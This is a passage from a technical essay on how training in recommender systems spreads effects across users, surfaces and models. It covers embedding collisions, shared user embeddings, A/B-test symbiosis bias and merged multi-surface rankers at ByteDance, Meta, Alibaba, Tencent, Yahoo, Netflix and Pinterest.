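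Over many steps, rows also influence one another. Suppose *a* and *b* stay frozen in the worked example, and user 3 clicks item 1 after user 1 has. The push on user 3's row is proportional to item 1's row, which user 1's click has raised to 1.019, so user 3's row moves by 0.0191 instead of 0.0189. User 3's next click passes some of this small difference on to another item's row, which passes some to the rows of that item's other viewers. This is how collaborative filtering learns that people who like one thing tend to like another, even though the IDs themselves carry no information.

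With longer rows, the updates also share directions. When users click on the same item, their rows all move along a line set by that item's vector and the dense layers. Yu and colleagues analysed the gradients of tables trained on Criteo, a public set of advert clicks, and found that under 5% of the possible directions accounted for over 80% of the variation. They use this to store updates compactly, with low-rank adapters borrowed from work on language models. So even when each ID has its own row, the rows are not trained independently.

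Locality therefore holds only for a single step. During a long retrain, the dense weights change at every step, training updates nearly all the busy rows, and the rows affect one another. Exclusivity persists however long the retrain runs. In the worked example, the second surface would still forecast exactly 0.622 after the first surface had trained on 11 billion records, unless the second surface was retrained too.

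### Which changes reach users

Training changes a working copy of the model, so users see no change until the new weights reach the servers that answer requests. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how ByteDance transfers weights for models of several terabytes. The system tracks which IDs' rows have been trained since the last transfer and sends only those rows, about once a minute. If 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. The system sends the dense weights only once a day, when traffic is lowest.

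Under this timetable, user 1's click would affect the forecasts in two stages. Within about a minute, the servers would have the new rows but still the old *a* and *b*, so the forecast for user 1 and item 1 would rise from 0.622 to 0.627, while user 2's forecast for item 2 would stay at 0.622. At the daily transfer, the two forecasts would jump to 0.645 and 0.640. Between transfers, a model served this way changes only locally, even though training has also changed *a* and *b*.

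Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss of quality from running day-old dense weights with fresh rows, which they attribute to dense weights moving much more slowly than rows. If so, these shared weights account for much less of a day's learning in ByteDance's models than *a* and *b* did in the example. This is consistent with errors cancelling in large batches, though ByteDance measured overall quality, not how far individual forecasts moved.

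ByteDance also relies on locality when machines fail. Monolith saves a full backup of its training servers only once a day. In the company's illustration, a model with 15 million daily users spreads its parameters over 1,000 servers, and one server fails about every ten days. Each failure erases up to a day of learning for about 15,000 users, which ByteDance considers acceptable because the lost rows belong only to those users.

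In a test at Facebook, Maeng and colleagues restored old rows on a failed machine while the rest of the model continued from its current state. The model never regained the accuracy of a run without failures, and further passes over the data did not help because the model had begun to overfit. Saving the most frequently used rows more often reduced the accuracy loss to at most 0.017% in emulated failures. Training adjusts each row together with the dense layers and the other rows, so an old copy of a row may no longer suit the current model.

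### When two IDs share a row

Everything so far has assumed one row per ID. Many systems save memory by using a smaller table and a hash function, a fixed rule that converts each ID into a row number. Sometimes two IDs get the same row, which is called a collision. Both IDs then use the same parameters from that row, so training on one changes the other. If user 1 and user 2 had collided in the worked example, user 2's forecast for item 2 would have risen to 0.642 instead of 0.640.

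Liu and colleagues tested the effect of collisions on MovieLens, a public set of 25 million film ratings. Hashing reduced 162,541 user IDs to 149,970 distinct ones, a drop of 7.73%, and 59,047 film IDs to 57,361, a drop of 2.86%. They call these percentages collision rates, but the share of IDs affected is larger, because when two users collide, the count falls by only one although both now share a row. Under random hashing, these drops mean that roughly 15% of users and just under 6% of films share a row. A model with a separate row for every ID had a higher AUC than the hashed model from the first pass through the data onwards.

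In ByteDance's production model, different IDs had shared only some of their parameters. An ID could take any of 2⁴⁸ values, far too many for one table. Engineers divided each ID by 2²⁴ (16,777,216), then used the remainder to pick a row from one table and the quotient to pick a row from another. They added the two rows to get the ID's vector. IDs 5 and 16,777,221 both have a remainder of 5, but their quotients are 0 and 1, so they share one of their two rows. Two tables with 2²⁵ rows in total could therefore give every ID its own pair of rows.

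A training step on ID 5 moves both of its rows by the same amount, *d*, so its vector moves by 2*d*. The vector of ID 16,777,221 includes one of those rows, so it moves by *d*, half as far. Each row may serve up to 2²⁴ IDs, so a single ID could share a row with more than 33 million others. ByteDance replaced this scheme with a table that gives each ID its own row, and the production model's AUC rose. To save memory, the new table leaves out IDs that have appeared only a few times and deletes those that have been inactive for long enough.

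### A bound on interference

Sharing parameters need not do much damage if the sharing is sparse and random enough. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2009) derives a limit on that damage for Yahoo's spam filtering, where the goal was a personal filter for each of 433,167 email users on top of a general filter for everyone. The data had 40 million distinct words, so separate weights for every user and word would have needed about 16 trillion entries.

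All the filters share one array of *m* slots instead. The program makes two copies of each word in an email, a general one and one with the user's ID attached, and a hash function sends each copy to a slot. A second hash function assigns each copy a sign, +1 or −1. The email's score is the sum of the weights in those slots, each multiplied by the copy's sign and the word's value in the email.

Interference is the part of the score that comes from other people's weights. Let *x* be the list of word values in an email to one user, and let *w* be the array as trained by everyone else. Each word adds its value, times its random sign, times whatever weight the others have left in that slot. Plus and minus are equally likely, so the average interference is zero. Its variance is ‖*w*‖₂²‖*x*‖₂²/*m*, where ‖·‖₂ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Bernstein's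 inequality, a standard result on sums of independent random terms, then limits the chance that the interference is larger than some amount *ε* in either direction:

probability ≤ 2 exp[ −(*ε*²/2) / (‖*w*‖₂²‖*x*‖₂²/*m* + *ε*‖*w*‖∞‖*x*‖∞/3) ]

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest entry, ignoring its sign.

In an invented example, an email has 100 different words, each with a value of 0.1, so ‖*x*‖₂ = 1 and ‖*x*‖∞ = 0.1. The other users' weights, *w*, have a length of 100 and a largest entry of 0.5. With about 4.2 million slots (2²²), the chance of interference above 0.5 is at most 0.002%. With 262,000 slots (2¹⁸) and nothing else changed, that upper bound rises to 14%. Adding users also makes *w* longer, so the array has to grow to keep interference down.

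The proof assumes that the other users' weights don't depend on which slots this user's words hash to. That assumption is doubtful when all the filters are trained together in one array, because the weights then adapt to the collisions. The second term in the denominator also shows that one very large weight can do harm however many slots there are. A corrected version of the paper keeps the interference bound but replaces a separate, false theorem about distances between hashed lists.

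In the experiment, Weinberger and colleagues trained on ten days of email and tested on the next four, always setting the filter to wrongly block 1% of legitimate messages. With 2²² slots, the personal filters let through 30% less spam than a general filter alone. Collisions did little harm here, although they lowered accuracy at ByteDance, probably because an email has many words and one collision affects only a small part of its score. A user in a recommender may have a single row, so a collision there mixes everything the model has learned about that user with what it has learned about someone else. ByteDance's tables also had no random signs to help errors cancel, and Liu and colleagues point out that a few very popular IDs dominate real traffic, so some collisions matter far more than others.

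Even users who had labelled no training emails received almost 20% less spam. Their personal filters had learned nothing and could only add noise. Weinberger and colleagues explain that other users' personal filters captured those users' individual tastes, so the general filter better reflected what everyone considers spam. For users without labels, the benefit from the shared general weights outweighed any harm from collisions.

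## Find the routes that bypass separate parameters

In the worked example, the second surface's model kept predicting 0.622 no matter how long the first surface's model trained. That holds only while the second model's inputs stay the same and nobody retrains it. In a working product, some of a model's inputs come from other models, its training logs include responses to items that other models ranked, and its users also use the other surfaces.

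### One model's forecast as another's input

Suppose the Explore model forecasts a 5% chance of a click on posts that people click 10% of the time. A notifications model that takes this forecast as an input will learn to double it. When the Explore team corrects the error, the input rises to 10% and the notifications model starts forecasting 20%, although its weights have not changed.

The numbers are invented, but Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned of this kind of accident in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They called the general principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets the weight on each input based on all the other inputs, so a shift in one input can make the weights on the others wrong too.

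The derivative test from the previous section detects this route. If *x* is the Explore forecast, *θ* is a weight behind it and *z*′ is the notifications model's logit, the chain rule gives

∂*z*′/∂*θ* = (∂*z*′/∂*x*)(∂*x*/∂*θ*)

which usually isn't zero. Explore's weights take part in the notifications model's outputs, so they are not exclusive to Explore, even though the two models are separate files. A replay test can miss this. If an engineer replays a recorded request with the stored value of *x*, the notifications model gives its old answer. The replay has to recompute *x* with the new Explore model.

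Such links can accumulate when one team trains a small model to correct an existing forecast for a slightly different need, and another team then corrects the correction. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade and warn that it can reach a point where improving any single model makes the whole system worse. Links can also form without the model owner's knowledge, when a model writes its predictions to a log and another team starts using them. They suggest restricting access to predictions and labeling every data source so that software can trace what depends on it. These labels would also fill some of the gaps in a model inventory. The paper draws on engineering experience and gives no figures for how often these problems occurred.

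### When a shared embedding changes

Meta's advertising system has such links on a large scale. *Scaling User Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a few large "user models", each of which condenses many facts about a person into two vectors of 96 numbers. Hundreds of ads rankers take these vectors as inputs. One user model learns to predict clicks by training on about 6 billion examples a day from Facebook's mobile feed. Its vectors lowered the normalised entropy of rankers for adverts in the mobile feed (by 0.19%), Marketplace (0.08%), Instagram Stories (0.05%) and the Messenger inbox (0.35%). Clicks in the mobile feed therefore changed predictions on other surfaces, even though each ranker had its own weights.

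The user models retrain regularly, and each new version gives a different vector for the same person with the same history. From one day to the next, the average cosine similarity (1 means two vectors point the same way) was 0.87 for one of the two vectors and 0.97 for the other. When Zhang and colleagues tested a ranker on vectors from a version it had not been trained on, the vectors improved its normalised entropy by only 0.014%. Averaging each person's vector over three versions raised the improvement to 0.127%, so the mismatch had removed almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Freezing the user model would avoid the mismatch, but in another test, with a smaller user model, a month-old frozen version gave an improvement of only 0.034%, compared with 0.126% for one that kept training.

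Part of the reason is that many embedding models score a user and an item by the dot product of their vectors, which stays the same if both vectors rotate together. One training run might give a user and an item the vector (1, 0), and the next might give both (0, 1). The score is 1 either way, so nothing in training favours one orientation. But a ranker that has learned to multiply the user's first number by 2 gets 2 from the first run and 0 from the second. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) concludes that successive versions are misaligned by default, and restores compatibility by rotating each new version to match a fixed reference version. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) uses a related transformation to give each dimension a stable meaning.

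In *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings*, Hu, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained five successive versions of an embedding model to predict which products Amazon users would review next, with more data each time and larger networks in later versions. They also trained small separate models on the first version's embeddings for five other tasks, such as predicting whether a product's average rating would be high, and never retrained them. When these models received embeddings from later versions instead, their performance fell by 22% to 31%, depending on the product category. For musical instruments, average AUC fell from 0.69 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

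Continuing to train the old network, instead of starting afresh, reduced the loss to between 5% and 7%. However, it ruled out larger networks and left the embeddings 8% to 25% worse at their own task. The best method that Hu and colleagues found trains each new version together with a matrix *W* that converts its vectors back into approximations of the previous version's:

*W*ₖ*z*ₖ ≈ *z*ₖ₋₁

Multiplying several of these matrices converts a vector back by several versions. Errors could grow along the chain, so training also penalises the error that each older conversion would produce. With this method, performance on the other tasks fell by less than 0.7%, and the embeddings were about 3% worse at their own task. Keeping every old version running would avoid both losses, but a large company would have to compute and store billions of vectors for each version. A job-matching system described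 in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) uses a similar conversion, and it matched the old embeddings in online tests.

Other companies have limited when embeddings change. According to *General-Purpose User Embeddings based on Mobile App Usage* (2020), a new embedding model at Tencent would have required updating every downstream model at once, so engineers mostly kept the model fixed and refreshed only each user's data. Netflix stores each new version under a new key. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) explains that a ranker can adopt the new version through a settings change and switch back immediately if something gets worse. Each team can then choose whether to keep its outputs contained, though someone has to maintain the old versions.

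Undoing a release can also cause a mismatch. If a ranker and an embedding model both retrain daily and engineers restore last week's ranker, it will receive embeddings newer than any it trained on. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) gives a limit on this mismatch for user vectors built from the items in a 305-day window. If each item's vector has length 1, the user vector can move by at most the number of items that entered or left the window, divided by the number of items in it. With 300 items in the window, if three leave and three arrive, the limit is 6/300, or 0.02.

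Meta has since extended this sharing well beyond adverts. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe a fleet of user models that train on data from several surfaces at once. For example, an embedding for the feed learns from clicks on notifications. They preferred several specialised models to a single general one partly because a fault in a general model could affect everything that used it, a reason the older accounts don't give for keeping models apart. The *Mosaic* paper lists this as a qualitative advantage and reports no measured failures, and a faulty specialist would still affect every ranker that used its embedding.

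### Two algorithms, one log

An A/B test gives the current version of a system to one random group of users (the control group) and a new version to another (the treatment group). If both versions retrain on the pooled logs, each learns from data the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023).

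An example shows how it can reverse a result. Suppose users are known to click an old video 50% of the time. They would click a new one 80% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. A "greedy" algorithm tries the new video and keeps showing it as long as its recorded click rate is at least 50%. If the first viewer ignores the video, its recorded rate is 0% and the algorithm never shows it again. Otherwise, the algorithm drops the video as soon as non-clicks outnumber clicks. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that the video is ever dropped, whether after the first viewer or later, is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Over many such videos, the algorithm's long-run click rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%.

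An exploring algorithm follows the same rule for 90% of users and picks one of the two videos at random for the other 10%. The random picks eventually correct any bad start, after which only 5% of users see the old video. The exploring algorithm's long-run click rate is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%, six percentage points higher than the greedy algorithm's.

Now suppose the company compares the two algorithms using pooled logs. The first viewer ignores the new video and greedy drops it, but the exploring algorithm still shows it occasionally. Once three of the next four viewers click, the record is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and greedy starts showing it again. In the long run greedy reaches 80% and the exploring algorithm stays at 78.5%, because greedy uses the results of exploration without giving up any clicks. The company picks greedy for everyone and gets 72.5% on the next batch of videos.

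Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this happens quite generally among bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options and learn from the rewards. They compared algorithms by regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. When greedy runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, *T*. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its regret stays below a constant however large *T* gets. The other algorithm's regret still grows at least as fast as log *T*, so the test favours greedy, the worse algorithm.

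But if the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still picks the right winner, because extra data doesn't stop that algorithm from showing users poor options. Production rankers are far more complicated than these algorithms, but engineers can check whether a ranker explores too much or too little before they trust a result.

Li and colleagues also suggest that engineers gradually give the apparent winner more of the users and watch the average across all users. If the average falls, the apparent winner may actually be the worse option. In the example, the average would be about 79% with equal groups and 72.5% with greedy alone. The fall could come late, since even a small exploring group eventually supplies enough data, so a trial that stopped at 90% of users on greedy might miss it.

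Brennan and colleagues found some evidence in a live test on a large commercial recommender. The test assigned whole countries to either the existing algorithm or a new version that promoted recently published content. In the control countries, engagement with recent content was higher the more a country's viewing overlapped with that of the treated countries. In the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. Assigning whole countries reduces how much friends in different groups influence one another. But countries with similar tastes could have changed together for other reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

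Their simulations suggest the bias can be large. They had 100 artificial users choose among 1,000 items over 100 rounds, and tested four algorithms in pairs. The algorithms ranged from random recommendations to recommendations based on perfect knowledge of each user's tastes. In the worst cases, the test overstated almost tenfold how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations.

Both groups in these tests used the same product, so the results do not measure spillover between surfaces. They do weaken the claim that nothing visibly changed elsewhere, because companies look for side effects mainly by comparing a treatment group with a control group. If pooled data moves both groups in the same direction, the difference between them will be smaller than the true effect.

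### What it costs to separate the data

Brennan and colleagues write the outcome for user *i*, such as the number of clicks, as

*Y*ᵢ = *β* + *δM* + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*γ*

*β* is the basic performance of the user's algorithm, *M* is the number of items it can recommend, and *δ* is the benefit of each extra item. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ sets how much user *j*'s data informs user *i*'s recommendations. The value of that data, *γ*, depends on which algorithm user *i* has and which one user *j* had when producing the data.

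Suppose, with invented numbers, that two algorithms differ only in the data they generate. If everyone used the old algorithm, its data would add four clicks per user. If everyone used the new one, its data would add only two, so the new algorithm is worse by two clicks per user. The table shows what a test with equal groups would measure.

| Design | Clicks added, old algorithm | Clicks added, new algorithm | Reported difference |
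|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Separate log for each group | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Whole clusters of similar users, 20% of useful data from other clusters | 3.8 | 2.2 | −1.6 |
| Whole clusters, no useful data from other clusters | 4 | 2 | −2 |

With pooled logs, both algorithms learn from the same mixture, so the comparison doesn't show the harm. With separate logs, it shows half of the harm, but each algorithm has only half the data, which makes both look weaker than they would be after a full launch. The loss is worse when the groups are unequal, because a new algorithm with 1% of users would train on 1% of the data while the other trained on 99%. Engineers can make that comparison fair by setting aside a second 1% as the control group, but then both algorithms are short of data. Splitting the items as well as the users blocks more leakage, but leaves each algorithm with only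 half the catalogue.

Clusters keep most of the useful data together, but they are hard to define well, and they leave fewer independent units, which makes the estimate less precise. In one set of simulations, all three remedies reduced the bias. Splitting users and items worked best, and clusters worked least well.

Li and colleagues add that separate logs require separate counts of likes and two copies of any network that processes images or text. This duplication is hard to sustain for a company that runs many tests in parallel. Although engineers had kept their models separate for convenience, in this case it was more convenient to keep the data together.

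### Surfaces that share people

Two systems can affect each other even if they share no inputs or logs. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop and give the example of a web page on which one system chooses products and another chooses reviews. If the product system improves, people may click more or less on the reviews, and the review system will then learn from the altered clicks. This can also happen between companies, as when a bug in one investment firm's stock-prediction model changes prices, which then affect a rival's model.

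Surfaces in an app also compete for the same person's time, as Explore and Stories did for the golfer. If users like that spend 15 more minutes a day on Explore but only nine more in the whole app, the other surfaces have lost six minutes in total. A report on Explore alone would show only the gain. To find the loss, engineers have to compare the treatment and control groups on every surface, not only the one they changed. Separate parameters don't prevent such losses, because if the Explore model's objective is watch time on Explore, a minute taken from Stories counts the same as a minute the person would have spent outside the app. Sculley and colleagues do not estimate how large such effects are.

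Even a comparison across all surfaces can mislead when it involves advertisers, because both groups of users draw on the same budgets. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 a day at $1 a click, and the clicks normally come equally from the two groups. If a new ranker gets 80 clicks from the treatment group, the advertiser can pay for only 20 from the control group. The test shows a gain of 60 clicks, but a full launch would add none, since the advertiser can still pay for only 100. Engineers can avoid this by splitting each budget between the groups. Li and colleagues review related problems, including one that affects creators, where boosting 1% of new posts lifts them above the other 99%. That cannot happen when every new post gets the boost.

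Creators may also change what they make in response to a ranking system, as happened after Facebook changed its feed's objective in 2018. A test that splits only the viewers would miss this, because both groups see posts from the same creators.

All these changes in behaviour end up in the logs, so they reach the neighbouring models' weights at the next retrain. Separate parameters stopped one model's training from directly rewriting another's weights, but they only partly contained outputs and effects in the world. The known spillover between Meta's ads rankers through shared embeddings was mild, with clicks in Facebook's feed making forecasts in Messenger slightly more accurate. Meta's tests would have missed most other effects, but the result gives some support to the idea that the objective, or the narrow output, kept spillover mild even where the parameters did not block it.

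## Merge the surfaces and measure what crosses

Several companies have replaced rankers that each served one surface with a single model that serves many. The merged models still predict clicks, purchases or relevance, so the objective stays roughly the same while much of the isolation disappears. Each merger is therefore a natural experiment. If separate parameters were confining an effect to one surface, that effect should reach other surfaces after the merger. The experiment is imperfect because engineers usually redesign models when they merge them, and companies mostly publish the mergers that worked.

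### Four ways to share a network

The simplest way to merge surfaces is to train one network on their pooled logs. Every example then helps train every dense weight, and engineers have only one model to maintain. But people behave differently on different surfaces, and one set of weights has to fit all of that behavior.

A second design keeps one set of embedding tables but gives each surface its own dense layers. The surfaces still share almost all their parameters. *One Model to Serve All* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tables in Alibaba's everyday models are about 10,000 times the size of the dense layers, so even 20 private sets of dense layers would total only 0.2% of the size of the tables. Private tables would be much harder to train, because a small surface produces too few clicks.

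The third design uses experts, which are small networks that work side by side. For each surface or task *k*, a gate reads the input *x* and decides how much each expert counts:

output for *k* = *w*ₖ₁(*x*)*E*₁(*x*) + *w*ₖ₂(*x*)*E*₂(*x*) + …

Each *E* is an expert's output, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Similar surfaces can rely on the same experts, and engineers don't have to choose which ones in advance. The usual version is multi-gate mixture-of-experts (MMoE). Its gates use the softmax function, whose weights never reach exactly zero, so training an expert for one surface changes the predictions for the others at least slightly.

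Alibaba's own design, STAR, has one central network that all surfaces share and one private network of the same shape for each surface. To serve surface *p*, it multiplies the two sets of weights entry by entry and adds the biases:

*W*ₚ\* = *W*ₚ ⊗ *W*, *b*ₚ\* = *b*ₚ + *b*

*W* and *b* belong to the central network, *W*ₚ and *b*ₚ belong to the surface's private network, and ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A private weight of 1 leaves the central weight unchanged, so the private network only has to learn how its surface differs from the common pattern.

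Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central weight is 2 and the private weights are 1.5 for a banner and 0.5 for a feed. STAR multiplies central and private weights, so the weights in use are 3 and 1. Training on the banner then raises the central weight to 2.1 and the banner's private weight to 1.6. The banner's weight in use rises by 12%, to 3.36, and the feed's rises by 5%, to 1.05, although the training used no feed data. The next retraining on the feed can undo this by lowering the feed's private weight to about 0.476. STAR therefore allows spillover through the central weights, but private weights can correct it on each surface.

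### Nineteen surfaces at Alibaba

Sheng and colleagues trained these designs on one day of Alibaba's advertising logs, which contained billions of examples from 19 surfaces, and tested them on the next day's. The smallest surface supplied 0.5% of the examples and the largest 29%. AUC here is averaged over users, so it measures how well a model orders the adverts that each person saw. Every model in the comparison, including the fully shared network, also had a small extra network that took the surface's ID as input.

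| Design | What all surfaces share | What each surface has to itself | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Tables and dense layers | Its own ID row | 0.6364 |
| Private dense layers | Tables | Its own ID row and all main dense layers | 0.6398 |
| Gated experts (MMoE) | Tables and experts | Its own ID row and gate | 0.6403 |
| STAR | Tables and central network | Its own ID row, private network and normalisation | 0.6506 |

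Private dense layers beat the single network on 14 surfaces and lost on five. The losses were all smaller than 0.002, and some may be noise, since Sheng and colleagues give no margins of error. Gains were larger on average on surfaces with unusual click rates, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. Five surfaces had click rates above 12% or below 2%, and private layers improved results on all of them, by 0.0087 on average. On the other 14, where people clicked on between 2% and 5% of adverts, the average gain was 0.0017. In the single network, people's habits on the typical surfaces were apparently making predictions worse on the unusual ones through the shared weights. The only effect of this spillover was to put adverts in a slightly worse order.

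STAR beat the single network on every surface, by between 0.008 and 0.028 AUC. Most of that gain required few separate parameters. Deep networks usually normalise the inputs to their layers by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. The single network used the same average and spread for all surfaces. When Sheng and colleagues gave each surface its own averages, spreads and scaling factors, the network's overall AUC rose from 0.6364 to 0.6485. That is 85% of STAR's overall advantage, and the surfaces still shared all their ordinary dense weights. A model trained so that its internal numbers would not reveal the surface scored 0.6353, the lowest in the test.

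All of these models shared tables, so none was fully separate. Sheng and colleagues write that a separate model for each surface "performs much worse" because it has so much less data, but they report no results for such a model. Some evidence comes from another e-commerce study, *Scenario-aware and Mutual-based approach for Multi-scenario Recommendation in E-Commerce* (2020), which reports that one architecture ranked better when trained on pooled data than on each surface's data alone.

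The live test at Alibaba has the same limitation. STAR raised the click-through rate by 8.0% and revenue per thousand impressions by 6.0%, but those gains were over the single shared network. The test therefore shows the value of restoring some separate parameters for each surface and doesn't measure the effect of merging the surfaces.

Merging created one new dependency between surfaces, which Alibaba's engineers had to remove. Some surfaces are busiest in the morning and others in the evening, so when a shared model trains on examples in the order they arrive, its training data shifts from one surface's users to another's during the day. Sheng and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They now keep recent examples in a buffer and shuffle them before use. With separate models, a rush of clicks on one surface would not have disturbed another's training in this way.

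### The seesaw

Negative transfer occurs when a task does worse under joint training than it would if trained alone. *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)* (2020), by Tang, Liu and colleagues, describes a form of it at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, called the seesaw phenomenon, in which a shared model improves one task by damaging another. The tasks all belonged to a single surface, the video recommender in Tencent News, but Tencent, unlike Alibaba, included fully separate models in the comparison.

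One task was to predict the chance of a valid view, meaning that the user watches for longer than a set time, and the other was to predict the share of the video that the user would watch. The relation between these similar-sounding tasks changes from one example to the next, because some videos start automatically when a phone is on wifi, and a valid view then partly reflects the phone's connection.

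Tang and colleagues trained on seven days of logs and tested on an eighth day, with almost a billion examples in all. They then ran a four-week live test in which each design served a random group of users. The last two columns give the change per user compared with separate models.

| Design | AUC for valid views | Squared error for share watched | Views | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.6787 | 0.1321 | – | – |
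| Shared lower layers | 0.6740 | 0.1320 | −1.65% | −1.79% |
| Gated experts (MMoE) | 0.6803 | 0.1319 | +1.94% | +1.73% |
| Shared and private experts (CGC) | 0.6832 | 0.1320 | +3.92% | +2.75% |
| PLE | 0.6831 | 0.1307 | +4.17% | +3.57% |

With shared lower layers, the second task gained almost nothing and the first lost 0.0047 of AUC. That small loss came with a drop of nearly 2% in what people watched, so the spillover affected users as well as predictions. Another design reversed the trade-off, raising the AUC for valid views to 0.6823 but also raising the error on the share watched to 0.1346.

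CGC gives each task some experts that no other task trains, alongside the shared ones. Tang and colleagues introduced these task-specific experts because MMoE did not separate the tasks by itself. MMoE's gates could in theory have reduced an unwanted expert's weight almost to zero, but none did, and the two tasks ended up using the experts in similar proportions.

PLE stacks two CGC-style levels. In the lower one, the shared part also draws on each task's own experts, so PLE isolates the tasks less than CGC does. It still did better in the live test. Isolation helped up to a point, but too much of it also kept out useful information.

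How much two tasks interfere depends heavily on which tasks they are. When Tang and colleagues combined predicting the share of a video watched with predicting ordinary clicks, most designs improved both predictions. On public shopping data from Taobao, MMoE raised the AUC for clicks by 0.0006 but lowered the AUC for purchases from 0.6040 to 0.5738, by far the largest loss they report on recommendation data. PLE improved both click and purchase predictions on the same data.

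Other comparisons have also found negative transfer between domains. In *Pacer and Runner* (2024), every rival model that learned from several domains at once did worse than a single-domain model in at least two of ten domains, and at least one did worse in nine. *Automatic Expert Selection for Multi-Scenario and Multi-Task Search* (2022) reports negative transfer in all the rival models it tested on search in Alipay, a payments app. Each of these papers proposes a remedy, which gives its authors a reason to pick cases where older designs fail. The only failure these papers describe is a loss of accuracy on some surface or task.

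### Yahoo's country rankers

The oldest of these mergers comes from web search. In the 2000s, Yahoo trained a separate ranker for each country, and each needed its own expensive set of pages graded by human editors. In *Boosted multi-task learning*, Chapelle, Shivaswamy and colleagues (2010) tried to train the rankers together. A search for "football" should give different results in Britain and the United States, but many other searches should give the same results in both.

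Like RankNet's successors at Microsoft, their rankers are boosted decision trees. The score of page *x* in country *t* is

*F*⁰(*x*) + *F*ᵗ(*x*)

where *F*⁰ is a sum of trees that all countries use and *F*ᵗ is a sum of trees for country *t* alone. At each step, the algorithm fits one candidate tree to everyone's data and one to each country's, then adds whichever reduces the error most, allowing for a penalty that engineers can set for each. A tree added to *F*⁰ changes the scores everywhere, while a tree added to *F*ᵗ is exclusive to one country. In a typical run, the algorithm begins with shared trees and switches mainly to national ones once it has learned what the countries have in common.

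Chapelle and colleagues measured quality by the grades, from 0 to 4, that the editors gave the top five results. A result with grade *l* in position *r* earns (2ˡ − 1)/log₂(1 + *r*) points, so a page graded 4 earns 15 points in first place and 7.5 in third. They consider a 1% improvement in the total substantial.

A first test, with six countries and 11 input features, compared separate national rankers with three alternatives. The table shows the percentage change in the score.

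| Country | All data pooled | Other countries' data only | Shared and national trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| C | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| D | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| E | −2.9 | −3.6 | +0.3 |
| M | −1.7 | −6.4 | 0.0 |
| N | −1.2 | −3.1 | +0.7 |

Pooling hurt five of the six countries, even though each country's own data carried as much weight as all the foreign data combined. More surprisingly, the middle column shows that a ranker trained without country C's data did better in C than C's own ranker. In country M, the worst case, a ranker trained entirely on foreign data did only 6.4% worse than M's own. Ranking pages in one country is evidently very similar to ranking them in another.

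With about 500 features and pages drawn from the whole web index, the joint method improved results in nine of 11 countries. The largest gain was 6.9% and the largest loss 1.0%. Results depended on which countries were grouped together. When Chapelle and colleagues grouped countries by continent and language, country E did worse in every group they tried it in. In a separate small test, they searched all possible groupings of 11 countries to find the best partners for each. Country B did best with one partner and country A with seven.

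A search engine could also use the shared trees, *F*⁰, alone in a country that has no graded pages yet. On average, they scored 0.9% higher than a ranker trained on pooled data. Chapelle and colleagues attribute this to the national trees, which absorb local peculiarities that would otherwise end up in the common model. Yahoo's personal spam filters had improved the general filter for the same reason.

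This case is especially useful because editors graded relevance, so nothing in training rewarded clicks or time spent. The effect that crossed between countries was still a small gain or loss in ranking quality, much as at Alibaba and Tencent. This suggests that engagement isn't special in this respect, at least for models that only score and sort.

### Netflix and Pinterest

Netflix went further than merging similar surfaces and combined search with recommendation, which many companies build as separate systems. *Joint Modeling of Search and Recommendations Via an Unified Contextual Recommender (UniCoRn)* (Bhattacharya, Ostuni and Lamkhede, 2024) describes three earlier models: one ranked titles for a typed query, another found titles similar to a given one, and the third filled the search page before the user had typed anything. The merged model receives the user, the query, the country,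 the source title and the name of the task, and predicts the chance that the user will engage with a candidate title. When a recommendation task has no query, the engineers use words from the source title's name instead, so that the model can apply what it learned from searches.

The Netflix paper reports "either a lift or parity" for the different tasks but gives no figures for the effect of merging the models. Fully personalizing the merged model with Netflix's data about each member then improved its offline scores by 7% for search and 10% for recommendations.

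Bhattacharya and colleagues also warn that personalisation could override the query. Someone who watches a lot of crime drama might search for a cookery programme and get more crime drama. This would be more than a general loss of accuracy, because behaviour learned on one surface would carry over to another. It is the closest thing in these accounts to the spillover seen in language models. The engineers describe it as a risk to control, but they don't report whether it happened or how often.

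*MTMD* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaced nine light advert rankers at Pinterest with one. Each old model was trained on a single combination of surface and advert type. The new one uses gated experts and learns to imitate the heavier rankers further down the stack. Error fell by 12% to 37% for every surface, advert type and kind of click tested. In a live test, clicks per impression rose by 2.4% and the price of a click fell by 2.0%. The test gave the two groups of users equal advertising budgets to keep the comparison fair. However, Yang and colleagues also changed the architecture when they merged the models, so the gain cannot be attributed to sharing alone.

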